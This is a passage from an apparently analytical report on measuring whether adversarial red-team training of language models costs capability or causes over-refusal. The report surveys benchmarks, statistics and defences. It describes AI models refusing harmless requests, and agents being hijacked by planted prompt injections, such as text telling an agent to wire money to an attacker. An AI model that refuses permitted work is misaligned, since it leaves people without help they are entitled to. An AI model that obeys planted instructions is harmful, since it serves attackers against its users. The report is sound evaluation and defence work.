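a drop of 2 points. The standard error measures how much d would typically vary if the developer drew another 500 questions of the same kind. Here it is

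√( [ (30 + 20)/500 − d² ] / 500 ) = √(0.0996 / 500) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from a loss of about 4.8 points to a gain of about 0.8. Because the interval includes zero, the developer can truthfully report "no significant loss". But the interval also includes a loss of nearly 5 points, and the data fit a loss of 4 points as well as they fit no loss.

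Giving both models the same questions makes the result more precise. If each had answered its own set of 500, one set might have been harder, and the interval would run from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 3. Adding questions also narrows the interval, but slowly. If the models kept disagreeing on one question in ten, the developer would need about 3,800 questions to reduce the margin of error to 1 point either way.

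The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If a test repeats each problem in ten languages, a model tends to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

If a developer runs 20 tests at the usual 5% significance threshold, about one will show a significant change by chance even if the training changed nothing. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. It also makes real losses harder to detect, so a developer who hopes to find no loss can make that result more likely by running many small tests and correcting strictly.

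The interval above covers only the choice of questions, which is enough for a claim about one model, such as the one a company is about to release. A claim about a training method needs several training runs, because runs with the same settings can turn out differently. Liu and colleagues tested eight saved versions of one trained Llama model on harmless requests written to look like attacks. The versions answered 80.6% of them on average, give or take 7.1 points.

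### Setting an acceptable loss in advance

"No significant loss" is a weak claim because a small enough test will usually support it. On a test of 50 questions, a model could get eight questions wrong that it answered correctly before the training, and get three right that it had missed. Its score would fall by 10 points, but the difference would not be statistically significant.

A stricter method comes from drug trials. When a new drug is cheaper than the old one or has fewer side effects, researchers may only need to show that it is not much less effective. Before the trial, they choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. The drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin.

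With a margin of 3 points, the trained model in the 500-question example fails because the interval extends to a loss of 4.8 points. The test was too small to rule out an unacceptable loss, so this failure does not show that the model is worse. If the training had caused no real loss of capability and the models still disagreed on one question in ten, the developer would need about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points.

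The same model would pass with a margin of 5 points, so the developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results. The margin should be tighter for abilities where small losses build up, as in long agent tasks. The baseline should also stay fixed across releases. If each release may lose 1 point against its predecessor, five releases could lose 5 points in total without any of them failing.

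### Five published comparisons

Besides Guo and colleagues, four academic teams have published before-and-after scores that show where capability drops. Their methods differ from GPT-Red's, and most train against jailbreaks instead of prompt injections.

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The team started with 26,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites a prompt, the defender answers it, and a classifier judges the exchange. The defender earns reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The team also mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the model's conversational ability. With Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 74% to 37%.

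La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing one set of weights weakens the attacker, because every update to the defender changes the attacker too. Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a separate small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each role. Each adapter adds about 1% to 3% to the model's weights.

*MIXAT* (2025) trains a model to refuse harmful requests that have been altered by two attacks in sequence. The first rewrites the request in persuasive language, and the second shifts the numbers that represent the words inside the model in the direction that makes a harmful answer most likely. For each of 40 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B, at least one of the attacks in the evaluation worked before training. After training, at least one worked for 15% of them.

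An earlier method, latent adversarial training, attacks the model's inner layers in a similar way. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024).

For each experiment, the table gives one result of each kind, as percentages before and after training. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. TensorTrust comes from a prompt-injection game, and Guo and colleagues altered the version used here so that the model is allowed to reveal the secret.

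| Experiment | Model | Knowledge or reasoning | Instructions or conversation | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5-Mini | GPQA: 83 → 83 | Chat win rate: 71 → 66 | TensorTrust: 91 → 90 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU: 78.9 → 78.9 | IFEval: 80.4 → 74.3 | XSTest: 95.6 → 96.3 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Average of five tests: 74.5 → 73.8 | – | XSTest: 96.0 → 95.2 |
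| *MIXAT* | Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU: 77.7 → 75.6 | MT-Bench: 85.3 → 62.3 | XSTest: 99.2 → 40.4 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama3-8B | MMLU: 63.8 → 61.3 | MT-Bench: 83.9 → 82.9 | Own test: 100 → 99.8 |

### Knowledge and reasoning

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can keep its knowledge after this training. Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU score did not change, and the largest fall among their three other standard models was 0.4 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, enough to detect a loss of about 1 point. Their GPQA results are less informative because the models scored only 31% to 36% before training, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

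Guo and colleagues' unchanged GPQA score does not rule out a loss of capability, because they used the Diamond version of the test, which has only 198 questions. Even if the two models' results differed on only a tenth of those, the unchanged score would be compatible with a loss of about 4 points. Their other reasoning test, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. GPT-5-Mini already scored 93% on it, and GPT-5-Mini-R scored 94%.

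Sheshadri and colleagues found a 2.5-point loss on MMLU. A version they trained on refusals alone, without attacks on the model's internals, scored 63.9%, about the same as the original. This suggests that the attacks caused the loss. But they trained only three copies of each version, so the margin of error is about 4 points either way, and chance could still explain the difference.

*MIXAT* reports that Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points after adversarial training, while its ARC-Challenge score rose from 57.8% to 60.8%. A developer who had run only ARC-Challenge could have reported that the training improved general capability. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU fell by only 0.4 points.

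A second team's tests can also find losses that the first team missed. La Malfa and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam models on five sets of reasoning questions, using 300 from each. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 74.5% to 67.1%. Most of the loss was on commonsense questions, where its score fell from 69.9% to 50.3%, far too large a drop to be due to chance. The 7-billion model lost about 3 points on average, and the 14-billion model gained slightly.

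It isn't clear what the small model had lost. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. It may still have been able to answer correctly but failed more often to use the format that La Malfa and colleagues requested. The failure would matter to a user who needs that format, whatever its cause.

La Malfa and colleagues checked significance with McNemar's test and applied a Bonferroni correction. Like the 500-question calculation, McNemar's test relies on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The "±" figures beside their averages are less useful because they match the spread of scores across the five tests, which reflects how much the tests differ in difficulty and not how uncertain the loss is.

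Their own method barely lowered scores on the same questions. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points on average, and the 7-billion model lost 0.3. The 14-billion model scored exactly the same as the original on all five tests, which is surprising because its behaviour under attack had changed. The adapter may barely affect ordinary answers, or the table may contain an error.

These averages also leave out a failed run. One adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model worked normally after 50 training steps, but by step 100 it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests. The team disclosed this in an appendix and used a different adapter for its main results. Using another adapter is reasonable for judging a finished model, but it makes the training method look more reliable than it is.

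### Instructions and conversation

Instruction following declined more, with IFEval scores falling by between 5.9 and 8.5 points on all four standard models in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The main text of the paper relies on a different test, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on that test rose from 36.9% to 38.1%. The trained model seems to have written answers that the judge rated slightly higher but that followed fewer of the checkable instructions.

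The team trained several variants that help show where the loss came from. One learned from a fixed set of attacks instead of an evolving attacker but was otherwise trained in nearly the same way. It scored 74.6% on IFEval, against 74.3% for the full method, so the evolving attacker barely lowered the score.

Another pair of Qwen2.5-14B variants, neither trained on the ordinary conversations, differed only in whether the model had to write its reasoning and its answer between separate tags. The version with the tags scored 69.1% and the one without them 79.9%, almost the same as the original model's 80.4%. Most of the loss therefore came from the new format and very little from the attacks. Llama 3.1's score fell from 77.3% to 70.1% even without the tags, so some other part of the training lowered it. Someone who only compared each model before and after training would have attributed the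 whole loss to the attacks in both cases.

*MIXAT* shows the largest drop in conversational ability, 23 points on MT-Bench. Training on only one of its two kinds of attack lowered the score by less, about 13.5 points in each case. On a different model, Zephyr-7B, the team also varied the strength of the finished adapter. As the strength increased, attacks succeeded less often and the model gradually became less useful. This links the loss to the adapter. But the adapter had learned from ordinary data as well as attacks, and finding out how much each contributed would require a version trained on the ordinary data alone.

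Guo and colleagues tested conversational ability on a private set of questions typical of what ChatGPT users ask. GPT-5-Mini-R's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, was 5 points lower than GPT-5-Mini's, and a score designed to reflect users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%. They describe the overall capability regression as minimal. Both scores fell, but without a margin of error it is hard to tell how much of this is chance. For a chatbot, these scores arguably matter more than results in a mathematics competition.

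None of these five experiments includes a dedicated coding benchmark or a long agent task in its main results, although coding and completing long tasks are the abilities that matter most for agents such as Codex.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Guo and colleagues showed how much over-refusal depends on the design of the training data. Their training set includes harmless requests that an attacker has rewritten to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them. When they trained a version without these requests, its average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its average score on the over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

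With the extra tasks included, GPT-5-Mini-R scored 100% on the team's own over-refusal test, up from 79%. That test closely resembles the training tasks, so the 1-point fall on TensorTrust shown in the table is better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar requests.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect refusals. Liu and colleagues model the contest between attacker and defender as a game in which the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a safe and helpful answer. They prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, every answer the defender gives is safe. La Malfa and colleagues point out that a defender that refuses everything can also be part of such an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts that have no helpful safe answer, refusing is the defender's best reply,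 so the proof does not guarantee that the defender will be useful. In practice, Liu and colleagues counter this by including harmless prompts and penalising the defender for refusing them.

This worked well for the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-14B answered slightly more of XSTest's requests after training, and its score on harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%. It worked less well for a Llama model whose original safety training had been removed, which fell from 99.2% to 80.6% on the disguised requests. The variant trained on fixed attacks answered 89.4% of them, so training against the evolving attacker left this model answering fewer harmless requests.

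Training can raise a model's score on one refusal test and lower it on another. When Liu and colleagues trained the standard Llama 3.1 model without the reasoning tags, its XSTest score rose from 92.4% to 98.5%, but its score on the disguised requests fell from 98.4% to 52.8%.

Small changes on XSTest mean little. Liu and colleagues found that all three Qwen models answered slightly more requests after Self-RedTeam training, while La Malfa and colleagues found that all three answered slightly fewer. Every difference was seven requests or fewer out of 250. La Malfa and colleagues' paper also gives two scores for its own 7-billion-parameter model, 88.4% in the main results and 91.5% in a later breakdown. The original model's score of 91.2% falls between the two, so it's unclear from the paper whether the training made refusals more or less common.

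In *MIXAT*, Qwen2.5-14B went from answering nearly all of XSTest's requests to refusing about 60% of them after training, a change far too large to be noise. It still answered 90% of a simpler set of 40 harmless questions. Its MMLU score fell by only 2 points, so checking MMLU alone would have missed the increase in refusals.

Refusal results for latent adversarial training can vary widely between tests. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, which GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones in style. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. When the *MIXAT* team ran the released model on XSTest, it answered 63.6% of the requests, compared with 98.0% for the original Llama 3. Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1, where the XSTest score fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, or one request out of 250.

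The three results come from different models and requests, so they don't contradict one another. Results also varied between training runs. *MIXAT* could not reproduce the released model's robustness with the public code, and its retrained Llama 3 answered 84.4% of XSTest but was easier to attack than the released model. It also found the method hard to tune on Zephyr-7B, because gains in robustness came with steep losses elsewhere. One version's MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

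## Checking that the model still helps and still finishes its tasks

A model can look robust because it refuses legitimate requests that sound harmful. Researchers measure this by sending harmless requests and counting refusals. A model can also look robust because it ignores legitimate instructions or content that resemble an attack. This matters most for agents, and researchers measure it by counting finished tasks. GPT-5.6 needs both kinds of test because GPT-Red's attacks include both users' messages and text planted in an agent's tools.

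### Harmless requests that look harmful

Models rarely refuse everyday requests, so a test made of them would have to be very large to measure unnecessary refusals. Test designers therefore write requests that look harmful but are not. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others ask about violence in a video game or for a fictional character's private details.

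A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe requests, so the team also wrote 200 harmful requests by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, they changed "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, to "kill a person". A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill".

In 2023 Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe requests and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused only 14% without that prompt, so refusal tests need fixed conditions as much as capability tests do.

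*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write its test requests. A model with few safety restrictions produced 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, then rewrote each one into five requests that should be safe but still sound harmful. Three other models judged every rewrite, and about 80,000 passed by majority vote. The team also assembled a hard set of about 1,000 requests that at least three leading models had refused, and 600 harmful requests for contrast.

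When Cui and colleagues compared the automatic filter with experts, it passed 16% of harmful requests. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the requests it keeps are harmful, or 1,440 of the 80,000, which is more than the whole hard set. Harmful requests may be much more common in the hard set because it contains only requests that several models refused, so a model could be right to refuse a few percent of it.

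Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested in 2024, the ones that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order.

### Grading the answers

For XSTest's first results, two human annotators sorted each answer into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. They counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer was wrong, so a model whose answers had become vaguer or less accurate could keep its score.

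A cheaper method detects refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that". Cui and colleagues found that its results came within 2.4% of GPT-4's grading on samples from two models. But phrase matching misses refusals that are worded unusually and can count an apologetic answer as a refusal, so its results can be misleading if red-team training changes the model's wording.

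Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used two judge models from companies other than the tested model's developer, and counted a response as a refusal only when both judges labelled it one. On a deliberately difficult sample, the judges' shared verdict matched a human reader's 91% of the time. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled a response a refusal and the human reader labelled it an answer, so this method probably overstates over-refusal slightly.

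A classifier that looks for harmful content misses over-refusal because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a refusal is safe text and the classifier labels it "safe". The tests of disallowed content in the GPT-5.6 system card have the same problem. OpenAI scores them with a metric, "not_unsafe", that checks only that the output does not break OpenAI's policies, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

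### What current models score

In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 requests from ten public test sets to six current models and found that most of them answered nearly everything in the older over-refusal sets. OR-Bench's hard set still leads to refusals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the requests in that set, and a separate classifier blocked 17.4% before the model could answer.

Jordan also took the requests that each model had refused, except the openly harmful ones, and sent each one four more times. Many got both answers and refusals, so a developer who samples one answer per request will see some changes that are due only to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 144 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 105 and GPT-5.6 Sol on nine. The low figure for Sol is mildly reassuring, although it doesn't count requests that Sol refused every time.

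Refusals are far more common in specialised fields. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items, nearly all because of a restriction on cyber content. Its score is about 26% if refusals count as failures and 44.9% if they are left out.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares Fable 5 with three other models. On every benchmark where Fable 5 refused more than a negligible share of questions, it ranked last when refusals counted as errors and first when they did not. Of the 258 medical exam questions in MedQA that Fable 5 missed, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models.

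Small tests in such fields can exaggerate how often a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology requests, but this figure comes from only 12 requests, each sent five times. Refusal rates also depend on framing. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the full set of requests under the standard framing and 86.7% under one of the alternatives.

A developer should count wrong answers, refusals by the model and blocks by an outside classifier separately, because red-team training changes the model, whereas a new classifier can raise the number of blocks without changing it. OpenAI added such classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. It acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users, who may retry a blocked prompt on a less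 capable model. Users would experience those blocks as over-refusal even if training on GPT-Red's attacks had caused no over-refusal.

### Three measures for agents

An agent can fail its user without refusing. It may skip a step, stop halfway or carry out an attacker's instructions along with the user's. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates email, messaging, travel and banking services, with 97 user tasks. It combines these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and planted text tells it to send money to the attacker.

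A program checks the final state of the inboxes and accounts to see who got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
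- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

A weak agent can look robust if only attack success is measured. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. Benign utility, the share of tasks an agent completes when it isn't under attack, shows whether the agent is competent enough for a low attack success rate to be evidence of robustness.

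Utility under attack also reflects how much attacks disrupt the agent's work. For most of the 2024 models, the task completion rate fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. But an agent that gives up and one that wires money to a criminal count as the same kind of failure in this measure, so the hijack rate is needed to tell them apart.

### Choosing between two agents

Suppose a developer gives two agents the same 100 tasks, first without attacks and then with one attack in each.

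| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attack | 80 | 55 |
| Tasks completed under attack | 70 | 50 |
| Tasks in which the attacker succeeds | 10 | 1 |

A scores 25 tasks higher than B on benign utility and 20 higher on utility under attack, but B looks ten times safer by attack success rate. A developer might also report the share of its benign utility that each model keeps under attack, which is 87.5% for A and 90.9% for B. By that measure B looks slightly more robust, even though it completes fewer tasks under attack. If A were the model before red-team training and B the model after, a developer who published only the attack success rates would report a tenfold improvement and omit a large loss of usefulness.

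The better choice depends on how much harm a hijack does. If a completed task is worth 1, an unfinished task 0 and a hijack −c, then with an attack in every task, A is worth 70 − 10c and B is worth 50 − c. B is better when c is above 20/9, which means a hijack does more harm than about 2.2 completed tasks do good.

Most tasks contain no attack. If a fraction q of them do, B is better when

c > (25 − 5q) / (9q).

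If attackers target one task in ten, B is the better choice only if a hijack does more harm than about 27 completed tasks do good. If they target one in a hundred, the threshold rises to about 277 tasks, or about 46 hours of work if each completed task saves ten minutes. At that rate, A is the better choice for an agent that books restaurant tables, and B for one that can empty a company's bank account. The fraction q can also depend on which agent is chosen, because attackers have more reason to target the one they can hijack more easily.

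These thresholds are rough, because one hijack in 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as about 5%, which would raise the threshold of 277 to about 500.

### Instructions the user wants followed

AgentDojo's tool outputs rarely contain instructions that the agent ought to follow, so ignoring all of them barely lowers its score. Real agents can't ignore every instruction in a tool output. For example, a bank may ask for a one-time password that it has just emailed to the user, or a coding service may reject a change and tell the agent to fetch the latest version first.

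*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that each require the agent to follow at least one such instruction, combined with attacks to make 560 test cases. The table gives some of the results in percent. The paper's definition of utility under attack leaves out AgentDojo's condition about side effects, so the same case can count as both a completed task and a hijack.

| Model and defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
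|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o with ProtectAI | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o with PromptGuard 2 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 10.0 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |

ProtectAI, a filter that looks for planted instructions, could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text. This works well on AgentDojo, where only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, which all require the agent to do so.

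Testing benign utility alone can miss the harm a filter does. PromptGuard 2, another filter, caused no visible loss of utility when there was no attack. But when it detected an attack, it discarded the whole tool output, including information the agent needed, and utility fell to about a third of its usual level.

Meta SecAlign is the closest of these to red-team training. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to follow the user's request instead of instructions planted in data. With no attack present, the trained model completed five times as many tasks as the original. Resistance to attack can't explain that gain, so something else in its training or set-up must have helped. The hijack rate fell only from 11.9% to 9.0%, but the original model completed so few tasks that it probably failed at many of the attackers' goals too. The trained model was far more able to carry out an attack and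 still did so less often.

The same model looked much better on AgentDojo, where it completed about 80% of tasks under attack and attackers succeeded only 1.9% of the time. A developer who reported only these results would have overstated both the model's usefulness and its security.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, the model OpenAI uses as a baseline for several of its GPT-Red results. It completed 61.7% of tasks without an attack and 50.0% with one, and attackers succeeded in 5.0% of cases. Even if every successful attack had stopped the model from completing a task it would otherwise have completed, that would explain less than half of the 11.7-point drop. GPT-5 mini's completion rate barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.8%. The test had only 60 tasks, so some of the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The paper predates GPT-5.6. Running the same test on that model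 would show whether training on GPT-Red's attacks has made it ignore instructions it should follow.

Some of what AgentDyn counts as over-defence is arguably good judgement. Many agents paused to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them all to finish without asking. In one of the "helpful" instructions, a friend emails the user a username and password and asks them to buy a light bulb with that account. It would be sensible for the agent to check with the user first, unless the user has told it to act on the email.

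*AgentBoundary* (2026) uses matched versions of each task. In the harmful version, the agent lacks permission to take some action, such as disclosing a file. The hard benign version looks just as risky but grants that permission or makes clear that the data are synthetic. The easy benign version looks harmless. An agent that completes the easy benign version but not the hard one is probably too cautious, while an agent that fails both benign versions may be incapable of the task.

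*BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses fixed rules about policy and authorisation to judge whether a refusal was justified in longer tasks. A language model judges the cases those rules don't settle.

### Retesting published defences

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested several defences for both resistance and usefulness in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign (which predates Meta SecAlign), fine-tune a model on a mixture of clean and attacked data. Their developers had reported almost no loss of usefulness, because models with and without the defence won about equally often against an older OpenAI model.

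Comparing models against a weak opponent can hide a loss of quality, since a good model and a mediocre one may both beat it. Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model they came from. Equal quality would give a win rate of about 50%, but StruQ's model won 21.6% of the comparisons and SecAlign's won 36.4%. On seven language tasks with known answers, the original scored 0.65, StruQ 0.54 and SecAlign 0.48. On 200 MMLU questions, the original scored 0.45, StruQ 0.35 and SecAlign 0.34.

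These losses may come partly from the clean data, and comparing the defended model with a matched baseline would show whether they do. But Jia and colleagues warn that the two models can be equally poor, so that the comparison shows no loss. A developer therefore needs to compare the defended model with the matched baseline to measure the effect of the attacks, and with the original model to measure what users have lost.

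The defences also resisted attacks less well than their developers had reported. The earlier tests mainly used one planted instruction, to print "Hacked!". Jia and colleagues used many different instructions and a computer search for effective wording. On a scale where 1 means the model always did the attacker's task correctly, the attacks scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on the two benchmarks, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. Jia and colleagues ran this search on only 50 and 25 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the failures are too frequent to be due to chance.

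By contrast, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on an early form of the instruction hierarchy, scored 0.71 and 0.73 on ordinary tasks. Jia and colleagues conclude that it kept its usefulness, though they had no version without that training to compare it with. A simple handwritten attack still scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it. PromptGuard, the predecessor of the filter in AgentDyn, missed none of these attacks, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 89% and 84% of the clean data.

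### Retraining a model against a refusal limit

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how a developer can miss over-refusal even while trying to prevent it. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the job of making another model safer. That model was a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed.

Skye and Eam drew questions from XSTest and from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, and split them into two sets. GPT-6.1 Sol could test its work on the 338 development questions as often as it liked. Skye and Eam held back the other 337 until it had chosen a final version. Over 12 hours, it repeatedly wrote example conversations, trained a new adapter on them and tested the result. A combined score rewarded both safety and helpfulness. A version was ineligible if its refusal rate on harmless requests was more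 than five percentage points above the starting model's.

The table gives the results on the holdout questions. GPT-6 Luna graded each question three times, and the percentages are shares of those gradings.

| | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with harmful requests | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Refused harmless requests | 2.3% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

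The retrained model gave harmful help in one of 663 gradings, fewer than the official release. But it refused harmless requests in 25 of 348, exceeding the five-point limit it had met on the development questions. Picking the best of many versions on the same questions favours versions that happen to suit those questions, so a holdout set is necessary.

The combined score put the retrained model well ahead of the official one, even though the retrained model refused harmless requests three times as often. The 348 gradings cover only 116 harmless questions. If each question is counted once, the true refusal rate could be between about 4% and 13%, so the test was too small to show whether the retrained model exceeds the limit.

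Both sets of questions came from the same two sources, so this is a fairly easy test. Skye and Eam recommend that future tests use unfamiliar kinds of scenario and human review.

### Refusal tests that outsiders cannot see

Developers have good reason to keep a refusal test private, because public questions can end up in training data and make the scores less meaningful. But outsiders can't tell whether private questions are difficult, whether the grading is fair or whether the test resembles the training data. Resemblance alone can produce a large gain, as it may have for GPT-5-Mini-R on the over-refusal test its own developers wrote.

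Cui and colleagues found that developers of recent models had replaced XSTest with private tests, so they compared the developers' claims with their own results. For Llama 3, the two agreed closely. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3 made fewer unnecessary refusals than earlier models, and on OR-Bench's hard set Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of requests, down from 99.8% for Claude 2.1. But GPT-4o refused only 6.7%. The hard set exaggerates such gaps because it consists of requests that leading models had refused. Even allowing for that, Anthropic's claim was true but left out how cautious the model remained.

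Something similar may be true of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that it has "among the lowest over-refusal rates" of any recent model on harmless requests. Jordan's results on the hard set don't contradict this, since the classifier caused most of the failures there. But a user who gets no answer probably doesn't care which component caused it.

Outside tests can also show where a developer's general description doesn't hold. Anthropic states that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 produce fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. *GlobeBench* supports the first claim, since Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. But Opus 5 refused 64%, the opposite of what the second claim would predict. One unusual benchmark doesn't prove Anthropic's description wrong in general, but the description would have misled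 people doing that kind of work.

Developers can disclose useful results from tests they keep private. Anthropic reports that, on cyber-related cases in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more often. Customers can weigh the added safety against the lost helpfulness, which they can't do with OpenAI's one-sentence assurance about GPT-5.6. OpenAI could keep its questions secret and still publish the number of requests, the grading rule, a few examples and both models' scores. If it also ran OR-Bench or AgentDyn, outsiders could check those results themselves.

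## Checking the other safety evaluations

In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had become more robust without losing normal capabilities or refusing legitimate requests. The statement did not cover other safety tests, such as how the model handles requests for gory content or a user who talks about suicide. Those results, which OpenAI publishes in its system cards, are mixed. GPT-5.6 makes fewer factual errors than its predecessors and is about as hard to jailbreak, but it scores worse on several tests of content and conduct.

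### Why resistance to injection says little about other safety

To resist a prompt injection, a model has to work out who wrote an instruction and whether that person has the authority to give it. Most other safety problems don't depend on authority. When a user asks for a gory story, the user has the authority to ask, and the model has to judge the content. A long conversation about self-harm may involve no attacker. An agent may delete the wrong files while attempting the task its user gave it.

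GPT-5.6's adversarial training focused mainly on which instructions the model should treat as authoritative. GPT-Red practised some jailbreaks, including some about self-harm and biological risks, but Wallace and colleagues describe the attacks used in GPT-5.6's training as prompt injections.

The jailbreak results fit this account. In OpenAI's test, an attacker adapts and escalates over several turns to get the model to give harmful help. OpenAI reports that Sol did about as well on this test as its recent predecessors, although its resistance to injections had improved greatly. OpenAI is still revising the test and treats the results as a rough guide.

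After red-team training, a developer should therefore rerun at least these tests:

- forbidden content, such as gore or instructions for a crime
- jailbreaks
- long conversations with a user at risk of self-harm
- factual errors
- actions the user did not authorise
- cheating on tasks.

### Forbidden content

OpenAI's main content test uses difficult examples based on real conversations, many of which earlier models handled badly. The test runs without the filters that protect users in the finished product, so its scores measure the model alone, not how often ordinary users see forbidden content.

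In the July system card, Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.5 in seven of eight categories. In the eighth, gore, 70.8% of Sol's answers were acceptable, compared with 80.0% of GPT-5.5's, 60.0% of Terra's and 58.5% of Luna's.

Every gore score in that table is a multiple of 1/65, so the test probably has only 65 examples. If so, GPT-5.5 failed 13 of them and Sol failed 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Terra failed 26 and Luna failed 27, which makes a real decline across the GPT-5.6 family more likely.

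OpenAI also uses a method it calls deployment simulation to estimate how often a new model will break its rules in ordinary use. It takes past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, has Sol write a new final reply to each, and uses a classifier to look for violations. The simulation predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that forbidden responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. On the difficult examples, though, Sol's score for sexual content improved slightly, from 94.4% to 94.8%. A developer needs both kinds of test, because a model can improve on difficult examples while getting slightly worse in everyday use.

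In August, OpenAI released the new version of Sol for ChatGPT and compared it with the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most ChatGPT users get. The new Sol resisted every injection in the connector test, but several other scores fell. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers in some of the tests.

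| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Gore | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 97.0 | 91.4 |
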